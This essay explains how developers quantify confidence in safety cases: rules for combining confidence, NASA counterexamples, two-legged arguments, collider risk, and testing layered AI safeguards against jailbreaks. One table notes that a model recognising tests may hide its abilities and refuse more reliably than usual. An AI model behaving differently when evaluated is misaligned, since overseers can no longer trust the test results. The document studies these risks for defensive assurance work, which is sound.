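A developer who combines several safeguards has to estimate how often they will all fail, and how confident to be in that estimate. Suppose tests suggest that the safeguards together let through one harmful request in a thousand. The developer might be only 95% confident in that figure, because the test attacks may have been too easy. The 95% describes how good the developer's evidence is, not how well the safeguards work. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares it to a weather forecaster's confidence in a forecast of sun, if such forecasts had been wrong one time in 20.

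Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give a simple formula for putting the two together. If P is the probability that the safety argument is correct:

overall risk = P × risk if the argument is correct + (1 − P) × risk if it is wrong

If the stack would let through one request in ten when the argument is wrong, the overall rate is 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.1, or about 0.006. This is six times the measured rate, and most of it comes from the 5% doubt about the argument. Another layer that cut the measured rate tenfold would lower the total only to about 0.0051. The doubt sets a minimum risk that more safeguards can't remove, much as a common cause does. A safety case contains many claims, each with its own doubt, so the developer needs a way to combine these doubts.

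### What the top claim rests on

Barrett and colleagues use Assurance 2.0, a method that Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) proposed as a stricter way to build safety cases. The case is a tree with a claim at the top, such as that releasing an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Layers of subclaims support that claim, and evidence is at the bottom. A step in the argument may also need a side claim that states the conditions under which the step is valid. If a developer argues that a system is safe because its staff have dealt with every hazard on a list, the side claim is that the list is complete.

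Bloomfield and Rushby want every step to be deductive, so that if the subclaims and the side claim are true, the claim above them must also be true. In many safety cases the steps are only inductive, which means the subclaims make the conclusion likely but don't guarantee it. To make such a step deductive, the developer has to state what is missing as a side claim that somebody can check.

Sometimes every subclaim is necessary, which gives the safety case a weakest-link structure. The misuse safety case by Clymer and colleagues fails if any of its three main claims is false. These claims cover other routes to harm, the strength of the safeguards and their upkeep. In other cases each subclaim is sufficient alone, as with redundant layers. For example, a mathematical proof that a program is correct and a long series of successful tests both support the same conclusion, and either can still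 support it if the other turns out to be flawed.

Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche (2015), in *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment*, call the first kind of argument "complementary" and the second "alternative". The first term is confusing because people also call two safeguards complementary when one catches what the other misses. Complementary safeguards make a system safer, but each extra premise in a "complementary" argument is another thing that could be false.

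### Rules for combining confidence

Suppose a developer has 90%, 85% and 80% confidence in the three claims of the misuse case. These invented figures are enough to compare the rules. In the table, c is the confidence in a claim and d is the doubt, 1 − c.

| Rule | Formula | Assumption | Confidence in the top claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | min(c₁, c₂, c₃) | The doubts overlap as much as possible | 80% |
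| Product | c₁ × c₂ × c₃ | The claims are independent | 61% |
| Sum of doubts | 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + d₃), or 0 if this is negative | None | 55% |

Taking the minimum is the weakest-link rule. When every premise is necessary, it is the most optimistic of the three, even though it sounds cautious. The true figure can lie anywhere from 55% to 80%, by the same Fréchet bounds that apply to miss rates, so a developer who doesn't know how the claims depend on each other can safely claim only 55%.

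The 2020 paper on Assurance 2.0 calls confidence a "weakest link" phenomenon and advises developers to have about the same high confidence in every claim. The advice is sensible, but the label could mislead because the weakest premise sets only an upper limit on confidence in the conclusion.

Noisy-OR is for premises that are each sufficient. It multiplies the doubts instead of the confidences, and also allows for evidence that gives only partial support:

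confidence = 1 − (1 − k)(1 − c₁v₁)(1 − c₂v₂)…

Here v is how strongly a premise would support the claim if the premise were true, and k is the confidence the claim would deserve without any of the premises. In *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument*, Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (2025) consider an algorithm supported by two pieces of evidence. They are 90% sure that the test results are accurate, but the tests cover so few of the possible cases that v is 0.17. They are 50% sure of an unchecked proof, which would establish the claim if correct, so v is 1. With k at zero, the confidence is 1 − 0.847 × 0.5, or about 58%. Checking the proof would help more than running further tests.

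Noisy-OR assumes that the premises fail independently. If someone used it by mistake on the three claims of the misuse case, with every v at 1 and k at zero, it would give 1 − 0.1 × 0.15 × 0.2, or 99.7%. The confidence in each claim would be the same as before, and the only error would be treating necessary premises as sufficient.

A Bayesian network can represent claims that are neither independent nor completely overlapping. It is a diagram with arrows showing which facts influence which others. An analyst supplies the probability of each fact given the facts that influence it, and software calculates the rest. For example, all three claims in the misuse case might depend on whether the developer's safety team is competent. Suppose there is a 90% chance that it is. If so, the claims are true with probabilities of 95%, 90% and 85%, and otherwise with probabilities of 45%, 40% and 35%. Each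 claim still has the same overall confidence as before, but the chance that all three are true is:

0.9 × (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.85) + 0.1 × (0.45 × 0.40 × 0.35) ≈ 66%

This is higher than the product because the claims tend to be false together. But the analyst has to supply seven numbers instead of three, and the additional ones are harder to estimate. For example, few people could say with much confidence how often an incompetent team keeps its safeguards running.

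Dempster-Shafer theory separates doubt that comes from evidence against a claim from doubt that comes from a lack of evidence either way. Ordinary probability combines the two. Each claim gets a belief, a disbelief and an uncertainty, which add up to 100%. Suppose half of the doubt about each claim in the misuse case is disbelief and half is uncertainty. One rule for necessary premises multiplies their beliefs, which again gives 61% belief in the top claim. It then multiplies the shares that are not disbelief (95%, 92.5% and 90%), which gives 79%, so disbelief in the top claim is 21%. The remaining 18% is uncertainty.

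That is useful because more research could reduce the 18%, whereas reducing the 21% requires changes to the system. But the many rules proposed for combining beliefs can give very different answers. A rule that averages the premises would give 85% belief here instead of 61%.

### A seven-part argument about cyber attacks

Barrett and colleagues applied the product and the sum of doubts to a small part of a safety case for an AI system that might help with cyber attacks. The claim was that if the system enabled a new type of attack, the developer would detect it and take the system offline within seven days. Three subclaims supported this: the developer would detect the attack within one day, update the safety case within five more, and take the system offline within another day.

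Each of the three subclaims had its own evidence and side claim, and another side claim covered the step joining the subclaims, so seven parts of the argument needed a probability. Multiplying illustrative values, including 60%, 90% and 80% for the three pieces of evidence, gave about 20% confidence in the claim. The sum-of-doubts method gave zero confidence because the doubts added up to more than 100%.

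They then worked backwards from a target of 95% confidence. If all seven parts are equally certain and their doubts are added together, each part can have a seventh of the 5% doubt, so each needs about 99.3% confidence. Multiplying the confidences gives almost the same answer, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. A complete safety case has many more parts. With 100 necessary parts, each would need about 99.95% confidence.

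Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could reach 99.3% confidence in claims about future attacks and the behaviour of poorly understood systems. They also point out that 95% may be too low where the possible harm is severe. They leave open whether a safety case can ever provide the confidence needed for catastrophic risks.

Multiplying confidences or adding up doubts also rewards carelessness, because a developer who adds another necessary condition to the case gets a lower calculated confidence than one who overlooks it. Assurance 2.0 lets assessors raise a result by hand to reward smaller, better-justified steps, but this makes the result harder for others to reproduce.

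Barrett and colleagues suggest two structures that might do better. One supports a single claim with several different arguments, so each added argument raises confidence. The other includes a probability in the claim itself. A developer might have little confidence that a system poses no cyber risk, but much more confidence that the chance of damage above a stated sum is below 1%. Similarly, in an example from the 2020 paper, an engineer is 90% confident that a system meets the third of four industrial safety levels and might, with some further work, be 99% confident that it exceeds the second. The developer then has to show that the weaker claim is strong enough to support the decision.

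The paper gets one detail wrong by describing the sum of doubts as relying on independence. The sum equals the total doubt if no two claims are ever false together, and otherwise overstates it, so it is an upper bound however the claims depend on each other. A developer can therefore still use it if the paper's three subclaims share a budget and a team, as they might well do in practice.

They propose getting the probabilities from a panel of language models playing the part of experts. Other people could repeat this more easily than they could with human experts. But the nine judges in Kohli's study provided only about as much information as two independent votes, so agreement within such a panel would be weaker evidence than it looked.

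### Counterexamples from NASA

*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, by the NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway (2016), is the most thorough criticism of these calculations. They reviewed twelve methods, of which five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or something close to it, and one used weighted averages. They changed a few details in the inventors' own examples and checked whether the answers still made sense. For nine of the twelve methods, they found a case where the answer did not make sense.

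Because the method averages over the hazards, good evidence about some can hide the absence of evidence about another. In an example with 21 hazards, an engineer has entered the wrong premises into a theorem prover, so the proof that one hazard is gone is worthless. The score for the whole system falls only from 0.801 to 0.765. If operating records show instead that another hazard occurs far more often than allowed, the score is still 0.777. The system passes the method's own test for acceptability in both cases.

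The score also depends on how finely someone divides the hazards. Graydon and Holloway merged 19 of the well-controlled hazards into one, without changing the system or the evidence, and reported that the score dropped from 0.765 to 0.079. The second figure seems to be a mistake, because it equals the total for the three remaining hazards divided by 21 instead of by three. Dividing by three gives about 0.555. Their objection still holds, since regrouping the hazards shouldn't lower confidence by about 20 points, but the effect is much smaller than they reported.

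A Bayesian method failed in a different way. In its example, confidence that a system was safe depended partly on confidence that the list of hazards was complete. When Graydon and Holloway lowered confidence in the list's completeness from 85% to 0.1%, confidence in the system's safety fell only from 89.5% to 86.4%, which is too high for someone who has almost no trust in the list.

Rules that multiply confidence levels have the opposite fault. Under one such rule, an assessor with high confidence or better that each of 20 hazards was under control ended up with very low confidence in the system. A second system, with 19 hazards certainly under control and almost no evidence that the twentieth was, got the same rating. Any threshold that rejected the second system would also reject the first, although an engineer would want to treat them very differently.

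Another method rated a list of hazards by asking whether a second person had checked it, whether someone had recorded who attended the workshops, and whether there was information on the staff's competence. Because the last question asked only whether the information existed, a list from two engineers with a long record of incompetence could score full marks.

Graydon and Holloway also looked for evidence that the twelve methods work and found empirical support for only two, from a study of 31 students and a survey of 21 safety experts. The study used the same answers to set up the method and to judge it. The survey recorded only whether experts thought the method would make assessments more accurate. Graydon and Holloway conclude that nobody should rely on any of these methods to decide whether a critical system enters service until there is strong, direct evidence that the method works.

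### Choosing the rule by how the claims are related

By 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby had stopped recommending multiplying confidences or adding doubts for general use. Both methods give very low confidence in any large case and take little account of the argument itself. In their new method, assessors first check that the argument is logically sound and look for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim. They calculate confidence only after resolving these defeaters, and choose the rule for combining confidence at each step based on how its subclaims are related.

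The table shows the main options for three subclaims with the same 90%, 85% and 80% as before.

| How the subclaims are related | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Each builds on the one before | Multiply, using the confidence in each claim given the earlier ones (here 90%, 89% and 95%) | 76% |
| Each covers a separate part of the risk | Weighted average (here with weights of 50%, 30% and 20%) | 86.5% |
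| One covers everything the others do | The highest confidence | 90% |
| Each supports the whole claim by independent means | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |

Assessors then multiply the result by their confidence in the side claim. If they are 90% sure that the three arguments are independent, the result falls from 99.7% to just under 90%.

In the table, the same three starting figures give anywhere from 0.3% to 24% doubt about the top claim, depending on the rule. A developer therefore has to justify the choice of rule at least as carefully as the numbers. For claims with more complicated connections, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a Bayesian network built by hand for that step. Software can't generate the network from the argument, because the argument doesn't record how the subclaims influence each other.

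They also reconsidered the cyber example. Detection, revision and removal happen in order, and the confidence in each later step is already conditional on the earlier ones having worked. The right calculation is therefore 48% × 81% × 56%, or about 22% before allowing for the remaining side claim, which is the same as the old product rule gave. The low figure was correct for this argument, so each part still needs 99.3% confidence under the new method.

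### Whether the new method survives the counterexamples

The counterexample about the incomplete list of hazards no longer works, because completeness is a side claim, and confidence in a side claim is multiplied by confidence in the rest of the argument. If confidence in the rest is 90%, then 85% confidence that the list is complete gives 76.5% overall, and 0.1% confidence gives 0.09%.

How the hazards are divided also matters less if each is weighted by its share of the risk. Suppose one hazard has 95% confidence, another has 50%, and each accounts for half the risk. The average is 72.5%. Splitting the first hazard into ten equal parts and giving all eleven hazards the same weight raises the average to 90.9%. If the ten parts instead share the original half of the risk, the average stays at 72.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby call the example contrived, and their main reply is that confidence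 in each smaller part would change too. Weighting by risk is the better answer, although it requires estimating each hazard's share of the risk.

Bloomfield and Rushby rely on reviewers, rather than the calculation, to solve the problem of the hidden hazard. They say reviewers would have rejected an argument with such a weak subclaim before anyone calculated anything. That works if the weakness is obvious, but suppose reviewers accept 21 equally weighted subclaims, 20 with 99% confidence and one with 60%. The average confidence is 97%, while the chance that all 21 hazards are under control is at most 60%.

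The average gives the chance that the system copes with one event drawn at random from the various hazards, which may be what an engineer wants to know about accidents. But an attacker can choose the hazard with the weakest protection. A claim that an AI system is safe against every listed type of attack requires every subclaim to be true, so the average is too high whenever confidence in the subclaims differs. Bloomfield and Rushby do suggest keeping the product and the sum of doubts as warning signs. In this example the sum of doubts gives 40%, which should prompt the reviewers to re-examine the weak subclaim.

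Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina (2021) point out in *A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases* that many Bayesian methods give a conclusion some credit even when a crucial premise is false, which is how confidence could stay at 86% despite a worthless list of hazards. Their network calculates only a lower limit on confidence and gives the conclusion no credit in that case. They report that it produces sensible values for the cases that Graydon and Holloway used against earlier methods.

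Neither reply addresses the more basic complaint that nobody has shown the numbers to be trustworthy. Graydon and Holloway suggested three tests. Different assessors should get similar results from the same argument, different sound arguments for the same system should get similar scores, and systems with high scores should have fewer accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby report no such tests of their method. AI developers would find the third test especially hard, since they have published few safety cases and hope to prevent the disasters it would need as data.

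### Leaving the numbers out, or only comparing them

Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that surveys and interviews have found little enthusiasm among practitioners for putting numbers on confidence, and that some engineers doubt a careful judgement can be "reduced to a number". Graydon and Holloway add that people may trust a precise figure more than an equally uncertain verbal judgement. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, engineers were worried about its seals in cold weather, but managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk.

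Describing probabilities in words can also mislead. Bloomfield and Rushby mention that officials understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways before the failed US-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. An AI company that calls a danger "very unlikely" leaves readers to guess whether it means one chance in 20 or one in 10,000.

*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) describes a compromise called Baconian probability, which counts doubts. A score of "8|10" means that the developer has resolved eight of the ten doubts reviewers raised, not that there is an 80% probability. The score shows that work remains, but not whether the two unresolved doubts are trivial or fatal. A developer could also improve it by raising and resolving more easy doubts.

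Hobbs and colleagues keep the percentages but use them only for comparison. They treat each confidence level as a starting point, change it, and look at the proportional change in confidence in the top claim. Their example is a safety case for a train control system, with 58 claims and 42 pieces of evidence. They also recorded who had produced and approved each piece, because the usual tree can't show that several branches depend on the same person or instrument.

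A program then searched for suspicious patterns and found that one reviewer had approved a 29-page report less than three hours after receiving it. The same reviewer had approved almost all the other verification reports, and casting doubt on those approvals cut confidence in the top claim by 68%. The obvious response is to have someone else check that reviewer's work, and the exact percentage hardly affects that.

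The best use of confidence calculations for AI seems to be finding subclaims that depend on the same evidence. A developer could record which red team, grading model and set of test attacks lies behind each subclaim, then lower the confidence in one of them wherever it is used. If the same grading model scored the refusals, the classifiers and the alignment tests, doubts about that model might undermine three branches of the safety case, even though each appears to have its own evidence.

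## Supporting one safety claim with two separate arguments

If several branches of a safety case depend on one grading model, the developer can look for a second argument that supports the same claim without using that model. Safety engineers call each argument a leg. If one leg is flawed, the other may still support the claim, much as a second safety layer may stop what the first missed.

Engineers made a two-legged argument for the protection software at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. One leg drew on the quality of the design process and the other on direct evaluation of the finished software. Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004) point out in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* that several standards recommended such arguments although nobody had a theory of how much confidence a second leg adds, and they begin to develop one.

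### Two kinds of doubt

In their account, a leg consists of a claim, some evidence, and the assumptions that connect the two. Suppose the claim is that a reactor's protection software fails less than once in 1,000 demands. Engineers simulate 4,603 demands, and the software handles them all. If the tests are realistic and independent of each other, this result gives 99% confidence in the claim.

The remaining 1% is doubt about the evidence, because a worse program might have been lucky. More tests would reduce it. But the tests might not resemble real emergencies, and running more of the same tests does nothing about that. Suppose the engineers are 99% sure of their assumptions, and cautiously treat the claim as false if the assumptions are. Their doubt is then:

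0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 ≈ 0.02

However many tests they run, it can't fall below 0.01.

A mathematical proof that the program matches its specification, by contrast, leaves no statistical doubt but assumes that the specification describes what the engineers need. Tests against the real requirements could expose a mistake in the specification, so a testing leg can make up for the proof's main weakness.

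### When a second leg reduces doubt

Let a be the doubt that a leg's evidence leaves when its assumptions are true, and r the chance that both legs' assumptions are false. If two valid legs give no more confidence than one, which is a cautious view, then:

combined doubt ≤ a(1 − r) + r

Suppose we have two arguments based on testing, and for each one we have 10% doubt about the evidence and 10% doubt about the assumptions. Either argument alone leaves 19% doubt about the safety claim.

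| Chance that both legs' assumptions are false | Combined doubt |
|---|---|
| 10% (always false together) | 19% |
| 5% | 14.5% |
| 1% (as if independent) | 10.9% |
| 0% | 10% |

Replacing one testing argument with a proof lowers the combined doubt to 1.9%, if the proof's assumptions are also 90% likely to be true and are independent of the remaining testing argument's assumptions.

A single shared assumption can undo most of this benefit. Suppose two legs each leave a total doubt of 0.05. If they are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.05², or 0.0025. Now suppose 0.02 of each leg's doubt comes from one assumption that both use. If it is false, both legs fail. If it is true, each can still fail for its own reasons, so the combined doubt is:

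0.02 + 0.98 × (0.03 / 0.98)² ≈ 0.021

This is about eight times the figure for independent legs. As with any common cause, adding a third leg that used the same assumption would barely lower it.

If one assumption is false, another that looks separate may be more likely to be false too. Engineers who discovered that their tests were unrealistic would probably wonder whether they had also misunderstood the specification. Using independent teams doesn't always solve this problem. Bloomfield and Littlewood cite a study showing that for more than a century physicists were overconfident about their measurements of constants such as the speed of light, even though laboratories around the world could check each other's work.

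### A testing leg and a verification leg

*The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) uses a Bayesian network to study the combination of tests and proof. The claim is again that a program fails less than once in 1,000 demands. The testing leg depends on an oracle, which is whatever decides whether the program responded correctly to each test. The verification leg depends on the specification. The legs are linked because people who get the specification wrong may well build a faulty oracle from it.

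In the model, a wrong oracle never reports a failure, and every program passes verification against a wrong specification. Both assumptions are pessimistic. The table shows the doubt left after a successful verification, 4,602 tests without a failure, or both, for two sets of beliefs an expert might hold.

| Expert's beliefs | Verification only | Testing only | Both legs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.045 |
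| Example 2 | 0.12 | 0.074 | 0.062 |

In example 1, the second leg removes almost two thirds of the doubt. Littlewood and Wright describe errors in the specification and the oracle as positively linked, but in their numbers the oracle is right 71% of the time when the specification is wrong and only 38% of the time when the specification is right. Few real projects would be like that. With a positive link of the same strength, their formula gives a combined doubt of about 0.09. In example 2, which does have a positive link, adding verification to testing removes only about a sixth of the doubt.

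In another example, the specification has a 20% chance of being wrong. The combined doubt is 0.00022 if the oracle is always right when the specification is wrong, and 0.098 if the oracle is always wrong in those cases.

### When good results lower confidence

Good results can also reduce confidence. In one of Littlewood and Wright's examples, the expert begins 99.6% confident in the claim. The program then passes 17,921 tests without a failure, and the expert's confidence falls to 66.8%.

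This happens because the test results are suspiciously good. If the specification is right, this expert expects the program to fail about four times in 10,000. That rate satisfies the claim, but it would produce about seven failures in these tests. There were none, so the expert's probability that the oracle is broken rises from 0.6% to 47%. A broken oracle often goes with a wrong specification, and a wrong specification with a worse program, so the expert also loses confidence in the program.

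*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) found the same effect in police line-ups. Witnesses make mistakes, so when many of them all pick the same suspect, the police may have biased the line-up. If there is a 1% chance of such a bias and a 50% prior probability that the suspect is guilty, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95%.

Adding a second argument can also lower confidence, even when each argument alone would raise it. In another of Littlewood and Wright's examples, confidence starts at 80%. Successful verification alone raises it to 96.6%, and 10,006 tests without a failure alone raise it to 99.96%. With both, confidence is 96.7%, which is lower than with the tests alone.

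Given this expert's beliefs, fewer than 1% of programs would pass verification against a correct specification, but all would pass against a wrong one. Passing therefore raises the probability of a wrong specification from 0.04% to 3.7%. The developer shouldn't drop the verification leg to keep the 99.96% probability of a correct specification, because that figure is right only for someone who doesn't know that the program passed.

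Littlewood and Wright don't claim that real experts hold such beliefs, and some of their numbers look unrealistic. They also found no case in which adding a helpful testing leg to a helpful verification leg lowered confidence. But their examples show that two argument legs, unlike two redundant layers, can do worse than the better one alone.

### The limit set by flawed arguments

The possibility of a flaw matters most when an argument concludes that a risk is tiny. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it is. The overall risk is then:

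0.999 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 10⁻⁶

This is a thousand times the report's estimate. Even a reader who is 90% sure that Ord and colleagues' correction is mistaken should raise the estimate to about one in ten million.

The chance that the report is flawed may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that medical journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of their papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

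Their main examples are particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider started up in the United States, physicists calculated that the risk of it destroying the Earth by creating "strange matter" was below two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of a flaw somewhere in the argument would be about 0.3%, far larger than the calculated risk.

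The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the argument that it was safe. The argument relied partly on the survival of the Earth and other bodies, but nobody would have been around to observe their destruction. The corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, so the flaw turned out to be harmless, but nobody knew that when the collider started up.

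The safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider gave several arguments that black holes would not be dangerous. Any black holes should quickly decay. If they didn't, they should be unable to lose their electric charge, and then cosmic rays would already have made dangerous ones. Even stable, uncharged black holes would either grow too slowly to threaten the Earth or would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. Each later argument covers some of the ways the earlier ones could be wrong.

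In the one-in-a-billion example, adding a second independent argument that also has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed would reduce the overall risk to about two in a billion. If the two arguments shared an assumption that had a one-in-10,000 chance of being false, the risk would be about one in ten million. Both figures assume that the chance of catastrophe is still one in a thousand when both arguments fail, but it could be higher.

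### Capability evaluations and safeguard tests

An AI developer might want to claim that releasing a model won't lead to a serious cyber attack. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes arguments that a system isn't capable of serious harm and arguments that it is capable but restricted. A developer could support the claim with one argument of each kind.

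The capability argument is that the model gives attackers little useful help even when testers switch its safeguards off. Barrett and colleagues examined a claim of this kind, that a system wouldn't help conventional attackers "even absent safeguards". The safeguard argument is that the model should be safe to release even if it is capable of helping attackers, because a red team failed to get past its refusals and classifiers.

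The two arguments cover some of each other's flaws. If someone steals the model's weights, the safeguard argument fails, but a model that can't help attackers is still of little use to the thief without further training. If testers underestimated the model's capabilities because they gave it poor tools, the safeguards may still work. But the two arguments probably share at least four assumptions.

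| Shared assumption | How both legs could fail if it is false |
|---|---|
| The model behaves in tests as it does after release | A model that recognises tests hides its abilities and refuses more reliably than usual. |
| The list of threats is complete | Neither team tests the kind of attack that later happens. |
| The grading model recognises dangerous help | Useful answers count as harmless in both sets of results. |
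| The testers are as skilled as real attackers | They miss both the model's full abilities and the best jailbreaks. |

Suppose each leg leaves a doubt of 0.05, and the two legs share 0.01 of doubt about the model's behaviour in tests and 0.01 about the grading model. The combined doubt is about 0.021, as before. If human experts grade one leg's tests instead, the legs no longer share the doubt about grading, and the combined doubt falls to about 0.012, even if the experts are no more reliable than the grading model. With a 1% chance of catastrophe when both legs fail, the developer still couldn't credibly claim a risk below about one in 10,000.

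The results of one leg also affect the other. If the red team gets a working cyber attack out of the protected model, both legs fail, just as a single failed test can refute a proof that a program has no faults. If the model can't write such an attack, the red team won't get one however weak the safeguards are. Testers can reduce that problem by scoring whether the model tries to help instead of how good its help is.

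As models improve, developers can no longer argue that they lack dangerous capabilities, as is already the case for GPT-6 Astra and cyber attacks. The developer then needs another argument, which could draw on how it built the model. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises AI safety cases for concentrating on tests at release. It argues that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout their development, and not just because test planes don't crash.

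For biological weapons, a development leg might be that the company removed dangerous material from the training data. That leg wouldn't depend on a red team's skill, although the company would still need tests to show that the removal had worked.

### One strong argument or several weaker ones

The risk that several arguments share an assumption gives some support to Delaney's preference for one strong argument that is easy to check. Suppose a strong argument leaves a 1% doubt, while three weaker ones leave 20% each. If the weaker arguments are independent, their combined doubt is 0.8%, slightly less than the strong argument's. If all three rely on an assumption that has a 3% chance of being false, their combined doubt is about 3.5%.

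Adding a second argument can also be expensive. Bloomfield and Littlewood mention a safety-critical system on the Paris railway that took 100 person-years of safety assurance for about 20,000 lines of code. The money for a second argument might be better spent on having another team check the first.

It is hard to know whether the strong argument really leaves a doubt of only 0.01. The strange-matter calculation looked strong to the experts who relied on it. A short argument is safer than a long one because it has fewer steps that could be wrong, but it can still rest on a false assumption that nobody has questioned.

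Bloomfield and Rushby allow several arguments for the same claim but reject the attitude that "if you don't like one subcase, you can use the other". Their method checks soundness first, so a developer can't make up for poor arguments by adding more of them.

A British standard for air traffic software suggests a sensible compromise in which the main argument is detailed and the second is deliberately simple. An AI developer could base the main argument on evaluations and safeguard tests, and at first release the model only to a few dozen vetted organisations that can't download the weights. The second argument would then be that few people could misuse the model even if every safeguard failed. This argument doesn't depend on the red team, the grading model or the model's behaviour in tests, but it no longer holds once the developer opens the model to the public.

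## How to show that one safeguard covers another's gaps

The safety case for a publicly available model usually depends on the claim that one safeguard stops what another misses. The developer can test that claim directly, and an outside reviewer can check the test.

### Stating a claim that a test could refute

A claim that one safeguard covers another's gaps is testable only if it specifies the cases, the attacker and the share of cases that the second layer must stop. The statement "our classifier provides defence in depth" specifies none of these, so no test could refute it. Suppose a company protects its public chat service with refusals and with a classifier that reads each request. It might claim that the classifier blocks at least 95% of the dangerous biology requests that untrained people send and the model would otherwise answer. That claim is false if the classifier blocks only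 80% of these requests in a fair test.

The company should derive the 95% from how much risk it can accept. If the model answers 10% of dangerous requests and the company wants at most 0.5% to get through, the classifier has to stop 95% of the requests that the model would answer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) favours such thresholds. Its *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* (2025) explains that they would let developers openly base release and access decisions on test results.

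The test requests must resemble those in the claim, which is difficult when there are many ways to cause the same harm. Clymer and colleagues suggest choosing tasks on which the safeguards are especially likely to fail, such as those that look very similar to innocent work. If testers can't get help with these, they probably can't get it with the others. The test will then, if anything, overestimate the miss rate, which is safer than underestimating it.

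The company also has to decide before the test whether referring a request to a person counts as stopping it, because the choice can change how useful a layer looks. If referrals counted as misses, Yang's fixed rules caught 17 dangerous actions that had got past all four judges, but only three if referrals counted as stops.

### Looking for shared dependencies and ways around both layers

Before running any tests, the company should list which of the common causes described earlier, such as shared training data or shared passwords, apply to its two layers. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on the underground experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, treats reliability, independence, response time and robustness as separate properties, so a barrier can have one without the others. For example, a classifier is reliable but too slow if it recognises every dangerous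 answer a minute after the user has read it.

If both layers run on the same servers, the company can switch a server off and see whether the chat service shuts down or keeps running unprotected. If both follow the same written policy, somebody who didn't write it should look for harms it leaves out.

The company then lists every route to the model and marks which layers operate on each. The classifier might cover the chat service but not a platform for contractors, and neither layer stops someone who has stolen the weights. Each route needs its own claim, because a good result on the chat service is no evidence about the others.

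### Measuring one layer on the other's misses

The company next runs the same requests through both layers and records both results. It has to do this in a test environment with blocking switched off, because in normal use a request that the classifier blocks never reaches the model. The company therefore can't tell from its ordinary records whether the model would have refused that request.

Suppose the company tests 6,000 dangerous requests.

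| | Classifier stops it | Classifier misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model refuses | 5,358 | 42 | 5,400 |
| Model answers | 582 | 18 | 600 |
| Total | 5,940 | 60 | 6,000 |

The classifier misses 1% of all the requests but 3% of those that the model answers. This 3% is its conditional miss rate, and it gives the joint miss rate without any assumption about independence:

joint miss rate = A's miss rate × B's miss rate on the cases A misses

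Both safeguards miss 0.3% of these requests (0.10 × 0.03). Multiplying their overall miss rates would have given 0.1%, a third of the true figure.

The classifier is still very useful, even though the two layers' misses are correlated. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that adding a second layer, B, to layer A reduces the share of attacks that succeed by A's miss rate times the share of A's misses that B stops. Here that is 0.10 × 0.97, so the classifier reduces the share of attacks that succeed by 9.7 percentage points.

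The same method works for three or more layers. The company multiplies the first two layers' joint miss rate by the third layer's miss rate on the cases they both missed. Bensalem and colleagues use a similar chain of conditional probabilities to calculate how often all three of their robot's layers succeed.

Later layers are hard to test because few requests reach them. Only 18 requests got past both the model and the classifier, and even if a third layer stopped all 18, its true miss rate on such requests could be as high as 15%. Testers can look for more requests that get past the first two layers, but the ones they find must be typical of those that real users would send.

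### Removing layers and testing the whole system

To see what each layer contributes, the company can remove one at a time and repeat the test. If removing a layer makes no difference, dropping it might save money and reduce false alarms.

Testing the removal of one layer at a time can mislead when two layers do the same job. If a company runs two nearly identical classifiers, removing either one changes almost nothing, but removing both could be disastrous. The company should therefore also test removing similar layers together, and should never drop two at once because each looked unnecessary by itself.

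Testers also need to attack the complete system, with the layers in their real order and the settings that customers will get. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked four pairs of safeguards as working systems, no pair let through fewer attacks than its stronger safeguard did alone. In the best pair, 66% of attacks succeeded, compared with 65% for its stronger safeguard alone.

Testers who know how the system works should be free to change their approach whenever the company adds or removes a layer. Prompts that failed against the old system may not be the best test of the new one.

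### Allowing for difficult cases and noisy results

As Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend, the company should also run every request on an unprotected version of the model, so that it doesn't credit its safeguards with stopping requests that would have failed anyway.

The results without safeguards also help explain why two layers miss the same requests. The company can group the requests by how easily they succeed without safeguards, then check whether the layers' misses are still correlated within each group. If they aren't, difficulty explains the shared misses, and buying a classifier from another supplier may not help much. But the company must not subtract the effect of difficulty from the joint miss rate, because a difficult request that gets through does just as much damage as any other.

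Results also vary from one run to the next. Alotaibi and Ahmed seemed to have a clear result on Llama-2 after running each attack twice, but a third run overturned it. Even with the randomness in the model's answers turned off, about 6% of responses changed when they reran identical prompts. A company should therefore run each test several times and report both the average miss rate and the share of requests that got through at least once.

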